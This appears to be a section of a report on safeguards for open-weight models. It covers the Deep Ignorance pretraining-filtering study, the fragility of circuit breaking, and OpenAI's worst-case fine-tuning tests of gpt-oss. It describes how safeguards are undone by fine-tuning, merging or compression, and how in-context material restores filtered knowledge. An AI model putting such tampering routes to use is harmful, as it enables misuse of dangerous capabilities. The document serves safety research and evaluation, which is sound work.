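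People who make fake nudes already use FLUX models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a community on the forum 4chan that makes such images, found that 35.9% of the LoRAs members shared were for SDXL and 29.5% were for FLUX. The original model doesn't need to be good at generating nudity, because the people making these LoRAs can train them on pictures that are easy to find.

### Deep Ignorance

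Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is much rarer than nude pictures. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving such knowledge out of a language model's training text would be a longer-lasting safeguard. They worked at the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. For safety, they used "proxy" knowledge, which consists of fairly harmless facts from related areas of biology.

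They designed a filter with two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a list of terms common in papers on the subject. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that it judges to be about the unwanted subject.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They used the full filter only for the last part of one model's training. For everything else, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, about one in twelve. This was simpler but removed a lot of harmless science.

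The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the history of bioterrorism. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they also used two harder versions. In one, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, they presented each option separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

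The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal handling of a chosen subject.

| Test | Filtered training text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Better than no safeguard | Slightly better than filtering |
| Each answer rated separately | No better than chance | Slightly worse than filtering |
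| After further training on ordinary text | Unchanged | Soon stops working |
| After further training on biothreat-related text | Holds for up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| With a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| After further training, with such a passage in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

The third row matters most for ordinary modifiers. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but it couldn't teach a filtered model virology.

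The fifth row shows the main limit the researchers report. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model that can search the web could therefore look up much of what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search without the model, so its help may add little. It may add more for someone who can find a paper but not understand it.

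Another experiment trained models on deliberately false biology instead of just keeping them ignorant. This didn't help, and it sometimes raised their scores on the real questions.

### How much further training is enough

The 10,000 steps covered 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the text in the original training, and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

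They expect finding good training text to be the harder part. The documents they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. That difficulty would stop far more people than the computing would, but only one person has to succeed and upload the result.

Methods applied after training have a worse record. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research in March 2026 and found that developers often reported their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested these defences, the best lasted several hundred training steps. Most failed within dozens, including some designed specifically to resist tampering, and those that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. The UK AI Security Institute says current methods can be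 undone in minutes.

The 10,000-step figure for filtering comes from the people who built the filter, so it isn't directly comparable with the several hundred steps found in outside testing. *Deep Ignorance* offers a fairer comparison because it tested both kinds of safeguard against the same attacks. In those tests, filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Safeguards in image models may also be becoming more durable. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a 2025 method that made image generators resist up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual pictures while still learning from harmless ones. If that result holds up under outside testing, the method would address the weakness that Black Forest Labs did not measure.

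Most of this research also considers only further training. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, such as merging two models or compressing one, and note that researchers haven't yet tested tamper-resistant methods against deliberate use of these changes. They don't know whether any method can make tampering hard enough to matter.

### Which abilities a developer can leave out

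Other work supports the main result of *Deep Ignorance*. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic found that filtering reduced harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones. But Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one filtering method was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers publish so little about their filters that it's hard to tell why. The model may have been too capable, or the filter too weak. Casper and colleagues leave open whether bigger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. O'Brien and Casper, the first two names on *Deep Ignorance*, both worked on the 2026 review, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not an independent check.

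Filtering seems to work best on precise technical knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of its training text, and it doesn't work well on behaviour. Two other research groups filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or go along with a harmful request. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training. It can only make refusals less important, by limiting the harmful information that the model learns.

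The knowledge to be removed also shouldn't be too narrow. In the research that Casper and colleagues review, removing a whole scientific field worked, but removing a niche topic didn't. They don't give a reason, but other research they cite shows that models can sometimes work out a missing fact from related text, which may be why. If so, the developer also has to remove harmless related material, which makes the model less useful to people who need that material. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their check for side effects because those subjects overlap with what they wanted to remove, so their results don't show how much a medical student would lose.

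Filtering training data is a poor way to stop a model from depicting nudity. The classifier used to filter Stable Diffusion 2.0's data couldn't cleanly separate clothed people from naked ones, so the model got worse at drawing clothed people. Anyone who wanted nudity could still find pictures in minutes and train the model on them. Filtering can still prevent accidental nudity and deter people who won't train a LoRA, a small add-on that changes what the model can draw.

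Writing code may be an even worse candidate for filtering, because the knowledge that helps a programmer find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Whether filtering can separate the two uses is unsolved, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer may not even expect a model to have the ability, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3.

### Testing for the worst case

A developer that can't leave an ability out of a model can at least find out how dangerous the model would be with every safeguard removed, and use that to decide whether to release it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built private versions of the model that were as capable as it could make them in biology and hacking, and compared them with other models.

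OpenAI tested whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to "High", a danger level defined in its own safety rules. An internal advisory group concluded that the larger gpt-oss model didn't reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after training with OpenAI's best tools. The modified versions also did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below High. OpenAI also examined whether the release would make dangerous biological help easier to get from open-weight models. It found that an existing open-weight model already scored about as well on most of its biology tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add marginally to what open models could do in biology, and say that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

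This is the right assumption to test, because other people decide whether to keep a guard model or system prompt. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the threshold itself, and it wanted to release the model. As O'Brien and colleagues say of their own tests, such tests can only give a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, because someone else may find a better attack. The tests also measure the risk at one moment, while the weights stay available and the tools people can combine with them keep improving.

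If developers compare each release with existing models, and each may publish something slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous open model so far, the risk can also grow a great deal without any single release looking irresponsible. OpenAI tested for catastrophic harms, and a finding that gpt-oss can't help much with a bioweapon doesn't show how well it would write scam messages with its refusals removed.

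Still, as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had published results from such tests run before release. They warn that there is no standard procedure for the tests, that results depend heavily on how testers carry out the attack, and that superficial safeguards could make a model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits in which outsiders get full access to the model and try to bring out its most harmful capabilities. It considers these audits and careful selection of training data two of the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models.

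The order of events matters too. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September 2026, Z.ai had already published the weights.
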